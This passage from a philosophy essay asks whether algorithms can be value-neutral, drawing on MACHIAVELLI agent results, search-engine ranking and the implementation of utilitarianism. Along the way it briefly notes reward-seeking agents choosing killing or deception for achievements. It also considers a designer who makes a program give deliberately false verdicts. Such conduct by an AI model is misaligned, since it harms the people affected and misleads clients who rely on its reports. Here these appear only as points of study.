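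They support this with results from Pan and colleagues (2023), who had agents play MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and chooses an action. The team labelled scenes and actions for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, stealing, deception and unfairness. In one scene, Sir Percy Renfrew, a masked hunter who has just promised to kill the player, turns to face a rescuer. The player can shoot Renfrew, grab his rifle or kick his legs away. Eliminating Renfrew earns an achievement, so an agent that pursues only achievements has an incentive to shoot.

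Swoboda and Lauwaert compare agents of the same type with and without a moral component. The first pair learned by trial and error to collect achievements. One had an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgments, which scored every available action for immorality. The higher an action's score, the less likely the agent was to choose it. The other agents used the language model GPT-4. One played without moral instructions. Another was told to be good, which included not lying, stealing or harming others. A third had similar instructions and was also told not to care about achievements.

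| Agent | Compared with the same type of agent without the moral component |
|---|---|
| Trial-and-error agent with a conscience | Better in 10 of the 13 categories; worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing |
| GPT-4 with moral instructions | Better in 12; marginally worse in deception |
| GPT-4 with moral instructions and no interest in achievements | The most moral of the GPT-4 agents overall |

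These are counts of categories, and Swoboda and Lauwaert don't report how large the differences were. The first result could be due to chance. If each category were an independent coin toss, an agent would come out ahead in ten or more of the 13 about 4.6 per cent of the time, and in 12 or more about 0.17 per cent of the time. But the categories aren't independent, since shooting Renfrew would presumably count as both killing and physical harm, so a lucky result is more likely than that. It would still be surprising if the instructions had made no difference to GPT-4.

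The results on deception are awkward for Swoboda and Lauwaert, who say honesty is one of the values AI can embody. They suggest that the conscience learned from examples that don't clearly mark white lies as wrong. That may explain the trial-and-error agent's results, but not GPT-4's, if GPT-4 was given the instructions they quote, which tell it not to lie. Perhaps some games can't be played well without lying. The experiment still gives more support to the claim that such agents can avoid harm than to the claim that they can be honest.

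Whether these agents refute the neutrality thesis depends on what the thesis is. If it is that no design can make morally better results more likely, Swoboda and Lauwaert need only one counterexample, and these agents are probably a good one. A safety catch on a gun is another, though it makes no decisions. Swoboda and Lauwaert want to exclude such simple devices. They deny, for example, that a cash machine has honesty embedded in it, even though it reliably gives honest information, because it has no internal representation of moral concepts. So they require more than good behaviour, which is all the game results measure.

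Pitt could accept every number in the study. He thinks a person or a group must endorse values, and he could say that the people who labelled the training examples endorsed them, while the agent only calculated with them. Running more games wouldn't settle this disagreement, because Pitt and his critics expect the same moves from the agents.

The study also doesn't show that an algorithm applying a moral view is value-laden by the designer criterion. Two designers with opposite values could both build a conscience that predicts ordinary people's moral judgments as accurately as possible. They are more likely to disagree about how strongly it should influence the agent. Suppose shooting Renfrew has an expected reward of 10 and an immorality score of 2, while kicking his legs away has a reward of 7 and a score of 1. If the agent subtracts k times the immorality score from the reward, it shoots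 when

10 − 2k > 7 − k, that is, when k < 3.

The agent shoots if its designer sets k at 1 and kicks if the designer sets it at 5. The designer has to decide how much success a wrong act is worth, unless whoever ordered the agent has already specified this. That decision is the same kind of value-judgment as weighing missed cases against false alarms in a heart scan, and someone would have to make it even if Pitt were right that machines have no values.

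### Four ways for values to bear on a choice

Some of these disagreements may come from the word "value-laden". Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguishes four ways values can relate to a choice: they can cause it, be affected by it, motivate it or justify it. Ward is interested in scientists' choices and in values other than epistemic ones (those that concern knowledge itself, such as accuracy). Sterkenburg applies the scheme to engineers' choices when designing an algorithm.

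In the causal sense, a choice is value-laden if someone's values influenced it. Ward imagines Keira, who wants to save money and picks out the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter. Her son Randall chooses the cutest of the ten. Keira's thrift influenced his choice, although he never thought about money. In what Ward calls the objectual sense, a choice is value-laden if it promotes or damages something good. City officials make such a choice if they build pickleball courts that cause neighbours to quarrel, because this damages the community.

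In the other two senses, a choice is value-laden if a value motivated it or if a value justifies it. A value can justify a choice without having motivated it, as with Peter, who became a vegetarian only to fit in with his friends.

The two causal senses are easy to satisfy. As Sterkenburg reports, Ward argues that people start research projects partly because of their values, and everything they later choose in the project follows from that decision. Values therefore causally influence every part of science. A choice also affects goods in the world, almost by definition, if mistakes about it have practical consequences. Sterkenburg draws the same conclusion about machine learning, except for algorithms that exist only as academic abstractions. Values influenced Jeremy because somebody thought moral advice was worth automating, and they influenced alphabetical sorting because somebody wanted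 to find names quickly.

Causal questions still matter. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health began encouraging researchers to report results separately by sex, because it was worried that they had long neglected female animals and patients. Ward notes that this policy has shaped many choices by scientists who may not know or care why it exists. It is well worth finding out which values shaped a program and whom it affects, but we learn very little if we are told only that some values shaped it and that it affects someone.

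Causal claims are also more informative when they concern a single choice instead of a whole program. Jeremy translates "very likely" into 0.8 and "somewhat likely" into 0.5. In Ann's case, the choice of 0.8 made no difference to the advice, because the seaside would have scored higher than helping Ben whatever probability Jeremy's makers had chosen for "very likely". The choice of 0.5 did affect Ben. If "somewhat likely" had meant 0.3, helping Ben would have scored 0.5 and the seaside 0.4, and Ann would have kept her promise.

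But the programmer may have chosen 0.5 because she thinks most people use "somewhat likely" for about an even chance. This is a belief about English, and she could defend it without mentioning promises. A choice can have serious moral effects even when the best reason for it is not a moral one.

The table applies all four senses to the two programs.

| Sense | Jeremy | Alphabetical sorting |
|---|---|---|
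| Values influenced the choice | Yes, since somebody wanted to automate moral advice | Yes, since somebody wanted to find names quickly |
| The choice affects something good | Yes, if it changes advice that Ann follows | Yes, if the order decides who gets to speak |
| Values motivated the choice | Depends on the programmer | Yes for Frogsort; perhaps not for a mathematician curious about the fewest possible comparisons |
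| Values justify the choice | Disputed for choices that can change the advice | Often for the method; not for the order of the names once the rule is fixed |

The motives behind a program are facts about its programmer. Suppose one person writes Jeremy out of love for Bentham and another writes the same code because she enjoys puzzles. Their choices differ in the motivational sense, but Ann would get the same advice from either program. Knowing the motives might help her decide whom to trust, particularly if she can't check the code, but it wouldn't tell her whether someone could have written Jeremy without taking a moral stand.

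The justifying sense comes closest to the designer criterion. Ward requires that the value really count in favour of the choice, even if other considerations outweigh it, whereas Kraemer and colleagues ask only what designers would have reason to do given the value-judgments they accept. Suppose a racist designs a lending program to turn down black applicants. By the designer criterion, his views give him a rational reason to do so. On Ward's account, they don't justify the design, because racism isn't a good reason for turning anyone down. The designer criterion therefore counts more choices as value-laden, and it is easier to apply when people disagree about ethics, since nobody has to settle first which values are sound.

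Ward thinks that people who seem to disagree about value-laden choices are often just using "value-laden" in different senses. That is true of much of the disagreement between Martin and Kraemer and colleagues. Martin can call Jeremy value-laden because it affects Ben without contradicting Kraemer and colleagues, who can call it neutral because a Kantian and a utilitarian would both have reason to write the same program. They would have something to argue about if a programmer who had read all of Bentham still had to decide for herself whether, say, Ben's disappointment should count for more when he is already unhappy.

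## Neutrality measured against a system's aim

If Bentham's theory leaves a choice like that open, the programmer has to make it on some other basis. In a paper forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Phillips-Brown defines neutrality so that such choices determine whether a system is neutral. By his test, the aim criterion, a system is neutral only if no value external to its aim plays a role in how it delivers its results.

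Suppose the law requires a government agency to distribute vaccines so as to save as many lives as possible, but the agency holds back doses from provinces that a rival party governs. The agency is not neutral, because it acts on party loyalty, which is external to its aim, rather than only on saving lives, which is internal to it. Phillips-Brown takes this idea of neutrality from debates about science, which traditionally aims at truth. A cancer researcher funded by a tobacco company is not neutral if she ignores evidence that would cost the company money.

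"Value" is a broad term here, and even truth can be an external value. In December 2016, Google's top result for the question of whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page that denied it. As Phillips-Brown points out, the page was relevant, because a false answer bears on a question just as a true one does. Designers who move the page down because it is false make a search engine less neutral if it aims only at relevance, but the engine can still be neutral if it aims at results that are both relevant and true.

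### What a system is for

The criterion is only as clear as the idea of an aim. In a 2024 draft, Phillips-Brown imagines an operator who promises relevant results but has secretly built a search engine to help a political party. When the engine hides a page about a scandal in the party, it departs from its stated aim but not from its intended one. Judged by the intended aim, it would fail to be neutral only if it departed from that aim, for example because its developers took less care to protect the party's women than its men. That carelessness would give the public more relevant results.

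Phillips-Brown now uses "aim" in a conceptual sense, to mean what a thing of a certain kind is for, whatever its owner wants from it. Otherwise, an operator could make a biased search engine neutral just by wanting it to be biased. His example is a copy machine that will not copy banknotes. The manufacturer may want this restriction, but a copy machine is for copying, and the concept of copying includes no exception for money. The restriction serves an external value, preventing forgery, so the machine is not neutral. Munton makes a similar point in *Answering machines* (2022). Companies run all the major search engines for profit, but making a profit is not part of what it is to be a search engine.

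Measuring neutrality against a system's aim works well for copy machines, because everybody knows what they are for. It is harder when a program is new and people have not yet agreed on how to use it.

### Why search engines cannot be neutral

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress that Google ranks pages neutrally, by their relevance. Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine could do this. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane" and the engine finds two pages.

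| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| How hurricanes form | In detail | Briefly |
| Another kind of disaster | Forest fires | Tornadoes, which are more like hurricanes |
| A particular hurricane | Hortense (1984), which killed few people | Katrina (2005), which people often discuss |

Page A is more relevant in one way, because it has more information about hurricanes. Page B is more relevant in others, because its topics are more popular and more similar to the search term. To rank the pages, the engine has to weigh these dimensions of relevance against each other. Suppose, to keep the sum short, that only information and popularity matter, and that page A scores 9 and 2 on them while page B scores 5 and 8. If information has a weight of w and popularity a weight of 1 − w, page A comes first when

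9w + 2(1 − w) > 5w + 8(1 − w), that is, when w > 0.6.

The aim of giving relevant results doesn't tell the designer whether w should be 0.5 or 0.7. Phillips-Brown concludes that no weighting is privileged and that the two pages are incomparable: neither is more relevant overall, and they are not equally relevant either. The engine still has to put one of them first, so some value other than relevance must help to decide. It might be the company's profits, if one weighting takes less computing power than another. (Phillips-Brown also argues that choosing a weighting at random would not make the engine neutral.)

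One objection is that the searcher's purpose settles the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. If the priest typed the question into a search engine, the most relevant pages would be about Sutton's character. For a would-be robber, they would be about how much money banks hold and how hard it is to steal. Phillips-Brown agrees that some purposes settle the weights, but not that all do. A child who searches for "hurricanes" out of curiosity has no particular facts in mind, and her curiosity doesn't determine how much popularity should count.

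On Munton's account, pages are relevant to the extent that they answer a question, and a vague search stands for a set of questions. For "devilled eggs", these include how to cook them, what they are, where they come from and how they got their name, and a good engine returns pages that answer a range of them. Somebody still has to decide which questions belong in the set and which come first, so the account does not fully resolve the case of the curious child. Munton suggests giving more weight to the most likely or most central questions, though these may be different questions.

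The engine also has to guess the searcher's purpose. In 2011 the scholar Safiya Noble searched for "black girls", looking for activities to do with her nieces, and the top results were all sexualised pages. Serving the majority of people who search the phrase would not be neutral, because, as Munton notes, there are probably far more black women and girls than people who use it to find pornography.

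### Are the pages really incomparable?

Phillips-Brown relies on a view that many philosophers share. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) argues that some questions of comparison, such as which room is messier or which mountain is harder to climb, may have only imprecise answers, and that questions of value are often like this. He thinks the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts, and he doesn't attribute it to vague concepts.

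Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, disagree. They hold that if two things can be more or less relevant at all, then one of them is at least as relevant as the other. They say the same of "good", "funny" and every other word that allows comparisons. Part of their evidence is how people reason. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. That wouldn't follow if the papers could be incomparable.

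They also argue from small changes. Suppose a clarinettist's career and a lawyer's are incomparable because each is better in some ways. Cutting the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars should hardly matter, so the careers should still be incomparable. After enough cuts, though, one more will make the clarinettist's career no longer good. Some lawyer's career should be incomparable with the clarinettist's both just before and just after that cut. But if the lawyer's career is good, it is better than the clarinettist's after the cut, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the clarinettist's before the cut. Either way, the two careers are comparable at one of those points.

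Dorr and colleagues attribute the apparent cases of incomparability to vagueness. People say that neither of two comedians is funnier when they mean that neither is *definitely* funnier, much as they say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald.

Phillips-Brown needs only the claim that multidimensional concepts sometimes lead to incomparability, but Dorr and colleagues deny that they ever do. If they are right, one of pages A and B is at least as relevant as the other, and a search engine might happen to have the correct weights. But its designer could not find those weights by thinking about relevance, so she would have to choose w on some other ground. Neutrality would then be unattainable for any engineer, though perhaps still possible in principle.

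### Overriding an aim and supplementing it

An external value can also affect the ranking when relevance does settle the order. A page about the basketball player LeBron James is more relevant to a search for his name than a philosopher's home page, whatever the weights. If the engine puts the philosopher's page first because he paid for it, money *overrides* relevance. Money only *supplements* relevance when the engine puts page A above page B because the operator earns more from page A, since relevance did not settle their order.

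In 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for ranking its own shopping service above more relevant rivals. One of those rivals was Foundem, a small British price-comparison site. In June 2006 it fell from Google's top three results to the 70s, while Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. Its founders later started a movement for "search neutrality".

On Phillips-Brown's account, the movement was demanding something impossible if it wanted rankings to depend on relevance alone. But its complaint about Google still makes sense, because a search engine can avoid overriding relevance with external values even though it has to supplement relevance with them. Even when an external value only supplements relevance, people can object that the company chose the wrong value.

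*Global* neutrality excludes external values of every kind. *Local* neutrality is weaker and excludes only values of a certain kind, such as political ones or the operator's financial interests. Phillips-Brown thinks local neutrality is possible. For example, a search engine is politically neutral if political values don't affect its rankings, even if other external values do.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it argues that political neutrality is unattainable in theory and, at present, in practice. Part of the theoretical case is that even doing nothing can favour one side. That is a point about effects, and Phillips-Brown can accept it. He imagines a little-known party that ranks low because the engine gives a lot of weight to popularity. The operator had no political motive, but the party can fairly complain, because another weighting would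 have reflected relevance just as well and ranked the party higher. It would not have this complaint if its pages were less relevant on every weighting.

Local neutrality faces a more serious challenge in practice. Developers train AI models on data that people produced and selected, so political values can influence the results without the developers intending it. Local neutrality may therefore be much harder to achieve for a language model than for a program like Jeremy, whose makers wrote every step.

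### Thresholds and double aims

Aims other than relevance can also leave results open, or in philosophers' terms *underdetermine* them. Phillips-Brown describes a program that sorts foster children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return to their families. The aim of identifying children at high risk doesn't determine whether "high" starts at a 20, 21 or 50 per cent chance of abuse. The doctors who set a threshold for heart disease could tie it to a decision, but the program's designer may have no such decision to base a threshold on if several agencies use the label for different purposes.

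An aim may also have two parts that conflict. American courts use programs to help decide whom to detain before trial, based on the risk that a defendant will commit a crime and the risk that he will fail to appear in court. Suppose one defendant has a 30 per cent risk of committing a crime and a 10 per cent risk of failing to appear, while another has risks of 25 and 16 per cent. If both risks count equally, the second defendant scores higher, by 41 to 40. If crime counts double, the first scores higher, by 70 to 66. Neither part of the aim determines how much weight each risk should get.

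Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is impossible for many, if not most, of the algorithmic systems that affect people's lives. Alphabetical sorting can be neutral, because the aim and the ordering rule determine the output. But this is true only if "how it delivers its results" refers to which results it delivers, as it does in all his examples. If the phrase also covered the sorting method, a programmer who chose Frogsort to save energy would be introducing a value external to the system's aim.

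### A program that aims to report utilitarianism's verdict

Phillips-Brown does not discuss programs that apply ethical theories, so applying his account to them goes beyond what he argues. Suppose Jeremy's aim is to report what hedonistic act utilitarianism recommends. The theory's values are then internal to the aim, so Jeremy can use them and still be neutral, just as the vaccine agency can be neutral while trying to save lives. The programmer's own belief that people should keep their promises is external to it, and overrides the aim if she secretly makes Jeremy penalise broken promises, as the Kantian saboteur did.

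Jeremy can therefore be neutral if utilitarianism settles every case. This assumes that nothing else makes a system non-neutral, since the aim criterion is only a sufficient condition for non-neutrality. If the theory leaves a case open and Jeremy has to recommend one action, an external value has to supplement the theory, however careful the programmer is.

A search engine has to put some page first, but a program like Jeremy, which reports a theory's verdict, can report that the theory gives none. Jeremy already does something similar when actions tie, by listing them all. The programmer would need to know which cases the theory leaves open, though, and people who disagree about a case may also disagree about whether the theory settles it.

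One possible gap resembles the problem with relevance. Parfit accepts that a pain may be twice as bad as another of the same intensity if it lasts twice as long. But when two ordeals differ greatly in both length and intensity, he thinks there is no scale for comparing them. The fuller version of Jeremy's algorithm multiplies length by intensity. An hour of pain at intensity 8 scores 8 and ten hours at intensity 1 score 10, so the program ranks the short, sharp pain as less bad. A programmer who thinks agony matters disproportionately more than discomfort might square the intensity first. The scores would then be 64 and 10, reversing the ranking.

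A hedonist can reply that intensity just means how bad a pain is per hour, so multiplying is correct by definition. But then whoever enters the numbers has to decide whether the sharp pain is an 8 or a 64. In Jeremy's case that would be Ann, who may find it as hard as the programmer did. Dorr and colleagues would say that one of the two pains is at least as bad as the other, but Ann still wouldn't know which number to enter.

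### Where the aim comes from

The argument so far takes Jeremy's aim as given. Suppose its aim were instead to tell people what is right. Jeremy would still use only internal values if utilitarianism is true, but if Kant was right, it would rank actions by a value external to its aim. We would therefore have to work out which ethical theory is true before we could tell whether Jeremy was neutral.

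The conceptual sense of "aim" doesn't clearly settle which of these descriptions is right, because Jeremy could be called either a utilitarian calculator, which is for finding out what utilitarianism implies, or a moral adviser, which is for giving good moral advice. Its makers presented it as giving advice according to one named theory, which favours the narrower aim.

Phillips-Brown recognises that an aim can fail to be neutral in another sense, because building a system for a certain purpose may favour some groups or ways of life over others. A program that reports which loan applicants a racist code of conduct would reject could be neutral by his criterion, if the code settles every case. The criterion therefore does not address whether anyone should build such a program, which is what matters most to a critic like Martin. It is relevant to whether a programmer who accepts the job has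 to add her own values, which is the harder question about Jeremy.

### Neither good nor bad

Phillips-Brown holds that neutrality is in itself neither good nor bad, and neither fair nor unfair. A program that neutrally applied a racist code would deserve no praise for its neutrality. A search engine that refuses to return images of child abuse, even to people searching for them, rightly lets an external value override relevance. Google's financial interests also overrode relevance, according to the EU, and that was wrong. The same conduct might be acceptable if there were forty search engines, each with less than 3 per cent of users and each open about favouring its own products, because people could choose another one.

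He therefore calls neutrality a false ideal and a poor defence against criticism. A company that answers a complaint by calling its algorithm neutral is often claiming something impossible, and even a true claim wouldn't show that the company had done nothing wrong. The important questions are which external values play a role and whether they override the system's aim or only supplement it.

The same is true of a program like Jeremy. Suppose its makers added a line that stops it from ever recommending that someone kill an innocent person, even to save five others. The line would override the aim of reporting utilitarianism's verdict, and a student using the program to learn what Bentham's theory implies would get a wrong answer. Most people would want to keep the line in a robot that acts on its own conclusions.

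## What an ethical theory leaves the programmer to settle

Those who argue that applying a theory is neutral assume that the theory and the facts together determine one correct output. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, describes a case that tests this assumption. A community hires engineers to build a moral machine, and all its members agree that one theory captures their values perfectly. The engineers still have to work out which version of the theory their clients mean, how it should guide decisions, which algorithm produces such decisions and how the machine will run in its surroundings. Even if everyone agrees on the version and how it should guide decisions, Stenseke thinks the choice of algorithm and the way the machine runs leave enough room to build a robot that completely fails to reflect the clients' morality.

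Real orders are often vaguer. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and found that many refer only to "deontology" or "consequentialism", without specifying which kind. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, show how much the word "consequentialism" leaves open by writing a simple version of it as a formula. The value of an act is

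v₁ + γv₂ + γ²v₃ + …

where v₁ is the expected value of the state of the world one step after the act, v₂ its expected value a step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much the future counts. Card and Smith point out that reasonable people may disagree about how good an outcome is, how likely it is and what γ should be.

A programmer who fills such a gap is applying the theory if its principle and the facts already determine the answer. If people who accept the theory and agree on the facts could still disagree about the answer, she is choosing a more specific theory. If the answers are equally good according to the theory, her choice is only engineering. By the designer criterion, she makes a value-judgment when she chooses a more specific theory herself, but not when the client's order already names it. The number of such choices left to her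 therefore depends on how the order is worded.

| Gap | The client orders "utilitarianism" | The client orders "hedonistic act utilitarianism" |
|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | More specific theory | Application: whoever can feel pleasure or pain |
| What welfare is | More specific theory | Settled: pleasure minus pain |
| How to compare people's scales | Application, if anyone can get the facts | The same |
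| Total or average | More specific theory | Settled on the usual definition: total |
| How far ahead to look | More specific theory, if it discounts later welfare | Application: later pleasures count in full |
| Where probabilities come from | More specific theory, then evidence | The same |
| When to stop searching | Mostly engineering | The same |
| How to break ties | Engineering, as far as the theory is concerned | The same |

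### Whose welfare, and what welfare is

Jeremy's input screen has a box for the name of a person. Suppose Ann's dog Rex doesn't mind either way about Ben's move, but would very likely spend the trip to the seaside miserable in a hot car. Ann can include him by typing "Rex" in the box, which adds −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 to the seaside's score of 1.2. The seaside then scores −0.4, and Jeremy should recommend helping Ben, which scores 0.3. Including Rex doesn't require a new moral decision, because hedonistic utilitarians count pleasure and pain wherever they occur. It is much harder to know whether a shrimp can suffer, but that is a question of fact. Someone who thinks that only human welfare matters holds a different theory, though both theories are called "utilitarianism".

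Utilitarians also disagree about what welfare is. Stenseke lists pleasure minus pain, a ranking of higher and lower pleasures, the reduction of suffering and the satisfaction of preferences, among others. Suppose Ben sings badly and wants to know the truth about his voice, although it would make him unhappy. A program that maximises pleasure may recommend keeping quiet, while one that satisfies preferences may recommend telling him. Learning more about Ben would not help a programmer choose between these definitions of welfare.

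Even a programmer who has settled on a definition needs data, and the data may contain value-judgments too. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical hypothesis a "mixed claim" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value-judgment. "Long commutes lower well-being" is a mixed claim. Researchers can test it with a survey, but they first have to decide whether to ask commuters about their moods or about their satisfaction with life, and that depends partly on what makes a life go well. Commuters may be in a bad mood for two hours a day and still be very satisfied, because living far out lets them afford a garden. Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, but to state the value-judgments openly and discuss them with the people concerned.

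A hedonist should clearly use the data on moods, so ordering a hedonistic program settles this choice. Ann's own entries are mixed claims if she predicts that Ben will be better off, but not if she predicts only that he will be delighted. Hedonism doesn't, however, provide a way to measure delight. Jeremy's numbers imply that a very pleasurable experience is exactly twice as good as a somewhat pleasurable one, and it is hard to say what evidence could confirm that.

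### Comparing people's scales

Suppose three people score two options from 0 to 10.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 10 | 0 |
| Ed | 4 | 6 |
| Fay | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 18 | 12 |

Option A wins by 18 to 12. But Dora may simply use bigger numbers than the others. A programmer who suspects this could rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Dora's scores then become 1 for A and 0 for B, while Ed's and Fay's each become 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins by 2 to 1.

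Which method is right depends on what the scores mean. Economists often work out people's utilities from the gambles they would accept. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that those preferences fix the utilities only up to a change of scale, because doubling all the numbers or adding five to each leaves them representing the same preferences. If Dora's 10 is this kind of number, it doesn't show whether she cares more than Ed does. But if it measures ten units of pleasure, a hedonist should add up the raw scores, and rescaling them is a mistake.

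Rescaling also introduces its own principle, that every person gets an equal say, whereas Bentham wanted to give every unit of pleasure equal weight. With only two options, it amounts to a majority vote. With three, the result can depend on an option nobody would pick. If we add an option C that Dora scores 5 and the other two score 0, C becomes Ed and Fay's worst option, so each of their 4s for A becomes 4/6. A then gets 1 + 4/6 + 4/6, or about 2.33, and B still gets 2, so A wins again.

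Comparing people's pleasures is therefore part of applying the theory, but the programmer may never get the facts she needs. Card and Smith doubt that anyone can yet measure individual welfare in a way that allows fair comparison. A programmer who wants people to have an equal say has a reason to rescale their pleasures, and her client will find it very hard to prove that she has misapplied Bentham.

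### Total or average

Suppose a program has to choose between a settlement of ten people, each with a welfare of 6, and one of twelve people, each with a welfare of 5.5. The choice affects nobody else. A program that maximises total welfare picks the larger settlement (66 to 60), while one that maximises average welfare picks the smaller (6 to 5.5). The programmers can both call themselves utilitarians, and neither has made a mistake about the facts.

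The difference doesn't affect Ann's Saturday, because the same three people exist whatever she does. Stenseke cites proofs that every theory of this type has some unwelcome implication if it meets several reasonable conditions, so a programmer who does face the difference may not find a version that nobody could object to. Maximising the total can favour a thousand people at 0.1 over ten at 6, since 100 is more than 60. Maximising the average can favour adding a person with negative welfare over adding people with positive welfare. If ten people have a welfare of 6, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 5.36, while adding five people at 3 lowers it to 5.

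### Looking ahead, guessing and stopping

Suppose a village can either repair its swings, which would bring 100 units of pleasure this year, or plant an orchard, which would bring 300 units in thirty years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.97, the orchard is worth 300 × 0.97³⁰ = 120 units, more than the swings. With a factor of 0.95, it is worth only 64. Card and Smith see no obvious moral reason to discount at all, and a hedonist can hardly have one, since a pleasure in thirty years is still a pleasure. But a programmer may use 0.95 as a rough allowance for the chance that the trees die. She is then making an estimate about the trees, though someone who cares less about future people could write the same line of code.

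Probabilities need a source, and the choice of source can also make the theory more specific. Some utilitarians judge an act by its actual results, others by what the agent expected, and others by what the evidence supported. If Ann wrongly believes that Ben enjoys lifting pianos alone, a program that uses her estimates and one that corrects them are answering different questions. (How cautious a program should be, and how it should model uncertainty, are further choices.)

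Searching for the best act can take too long. If Ann has three options on each of the next thirty days, she has 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible plans. A computer that checked a million a second would need six and a half years. Stenseke argues that nearly all the decision problems that ethical theories pose are intractable unless something limits them. A utilitarian should stop searching when the delay is likely to do more harm than a better plan would do good, but working out when to stop takes another calculation. So programmers use shortcuts. Choosing them is mostly an engineering matter, but a shortcut that ignores all tiny effects can overlook a tiny harm to each of a million people, and then it misapplies the theory.

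Jeremy lists all tied acts, but a robot has to pick one. Utilitarianism ranks them equally, though a designer who cares about promises has a reason to make the robot pick the act that keeps a promise. Detecting a tie also takes care. Suppose one act scores 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 and another scores 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2, so both total 0.6. Computers usually store decimals in a way that makes the first sum come out very slightly larger, so a carelessly written Jeremy would list only the first act as right. This is a bug that designers of every moral outlook have a reason to fix.

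### Doing right and deciding well

In 1971 Eugene Bales distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. A utilitarian can accept the principle of utility as the standard of rightness and still advise people not to decide by calculating. In 1984 Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to leading the life that does the most good but not to any particular way of making decisions. Such a man may visit his wife simply because he misses her, and would probably do less good if he calculated the consequences first.

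A utilitarian may therefore have utilitarian reasons not to write a program that calculates utility. Suppose that out of every 100 promises in Ann's town, 90 are better kept and 10 are better broken, and that each wrong choice loses 5 units of pleasure. A program that always prints "Keep your promise" leads to a loss of 10 × 5 = 50 units. If Jeremy, relying on hurried guesses, gets 20 cases wrong, the loss is 100. The one-line program does more good and gives the utilitarian answer more often. If an implementation is judged only by its output, the one-line program is therefore the better implementation of utilitarianism, even though it never adds up any pleasure.

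In other cases, a utilitarian designer may have a reason to make the program give verdicts she knows are false. Suppose Jeremy's calculations were always right, but people who learned that they may break one promise in ten soon started breaking five. She could then do more good by making the program forbid breaking promises altogether. A Kantian who had taken the job would make it give the correct verdicts, because that is what she had agreed to do. A convinced utilitarian may therefore be the wrong person to hire to program Jeremy. If the client wants to know what utilitarianism implies, her version would deliberately mislead the client, even if she meant well.

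Nilekani's *Second Order Consequentialism* takes the indirect approach further and argues that we should adopt whichever moral theory would have the best consequences if adopted. On this view, a client who wants the best results might have to order a Kantian program. So an order for "a utilitarian program" could mean a program that reports utilitarian verdicts or one that does the most good, and a programmer who has to guess which may well rely on her own values.

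### Can every theory maximise something?

It may seem that any theory could use Jeremy's last step, choosing the largest total. If so, a programmer could write a single maximising program that favours no theory and let each client supply the numbers.

Some philosophers think a non-consequentialist theory can, at least in principle, be restated as a ranking of outcomes. *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore 2007) proposes taking whatever the non-consequentialist thinks is relevant to whether an act is right and using it to rank outcomes. Suppose Ann can stop two neighbours from breaking their promises only by breaking one of her own. If every broken promise counts as −1, she should break hers, because −1 is better than −2. A deontologist who forbids this can count Ann's own broken promise as −10 and other people's as −1 each. Keeping her promise then scores −2 and breaking it scores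 −10. If Ben is the one choosing, the −10 has to apply to his broken promises instead of Ann's, so the program needs an input that identifies who is choosing.

Portmore argues that the recipe works for any plausible theory, and Peterson defends a similar result. A forum post about Peterson's result, *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, repeats an argument that the result favours consequentialism, because consequentialists can account for rights and duties, while theories based on rights and duties can't account for the importance of consequences. But the translation may also work the other way. In *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann mentions "deontologizers", who promise a non-consequentialist counterpart for every consequentialist theory.

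Critics deny that every theory can be recast as consequentialist. Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that consequentialism would be empty if it could include every theory, and that several sorts of theory cannot be recast. Theories with moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are difficult to recast because a program that picks the best option normally counts that option as right. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* describes at least five ways to recast such theories, so the programmer has to choose one. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks whether we should recast a theory matters more than whether we can.

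Maximising may be a neutral way to record a deontologist's verdicts, but it doesn't help a programmer find them. The recast ranking gives the deontologist's verdict when Ann can prevent two broken promises by breaking her own. When she can prevent eleven, breaking hers scores −10 and keeping it scores −11, so the program selects breaking it. A larger penalty only raises the number of promises at which this happens. An infinite penalty prevents it, but then a 1 per cent risk of breaking a promise and a 99 per cent risk both have an expected value of minus infinity, so the program ranks them equally. A programmer could write special rules for such cases, but she would first have to know the deontologist's verdicts.

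### What a reward can express

Computer scientists have studied a more exact form of the question in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much "reward" as it can. Reward is a number that depends on what happens. According to the reward hypothesis, maximising expected total reward can capture every goal or purpose. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that standard reward functions, which depend only on the current situation and action, cannot capture some tasks.

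In one of their examples, an agent faces two situations and must choose each of two actions exactly once. Suppose a household robot decides whether Clara or her brother Dan washes up after lunch and after supper, and a plan is fair if each child has one turn. The designer sets rewards c₁ and d₁ for choosing Clara or Dan at lunch, and c₂ and d₂ at supper. The two fair plans earn c₁ + d₂ and d₁ + c₂. The unfair plans earn c₁ + c₂ and d₁ + d₂. The fair plans together earn the same total as the unfair plans together, so they can't both earn more than the unfair ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

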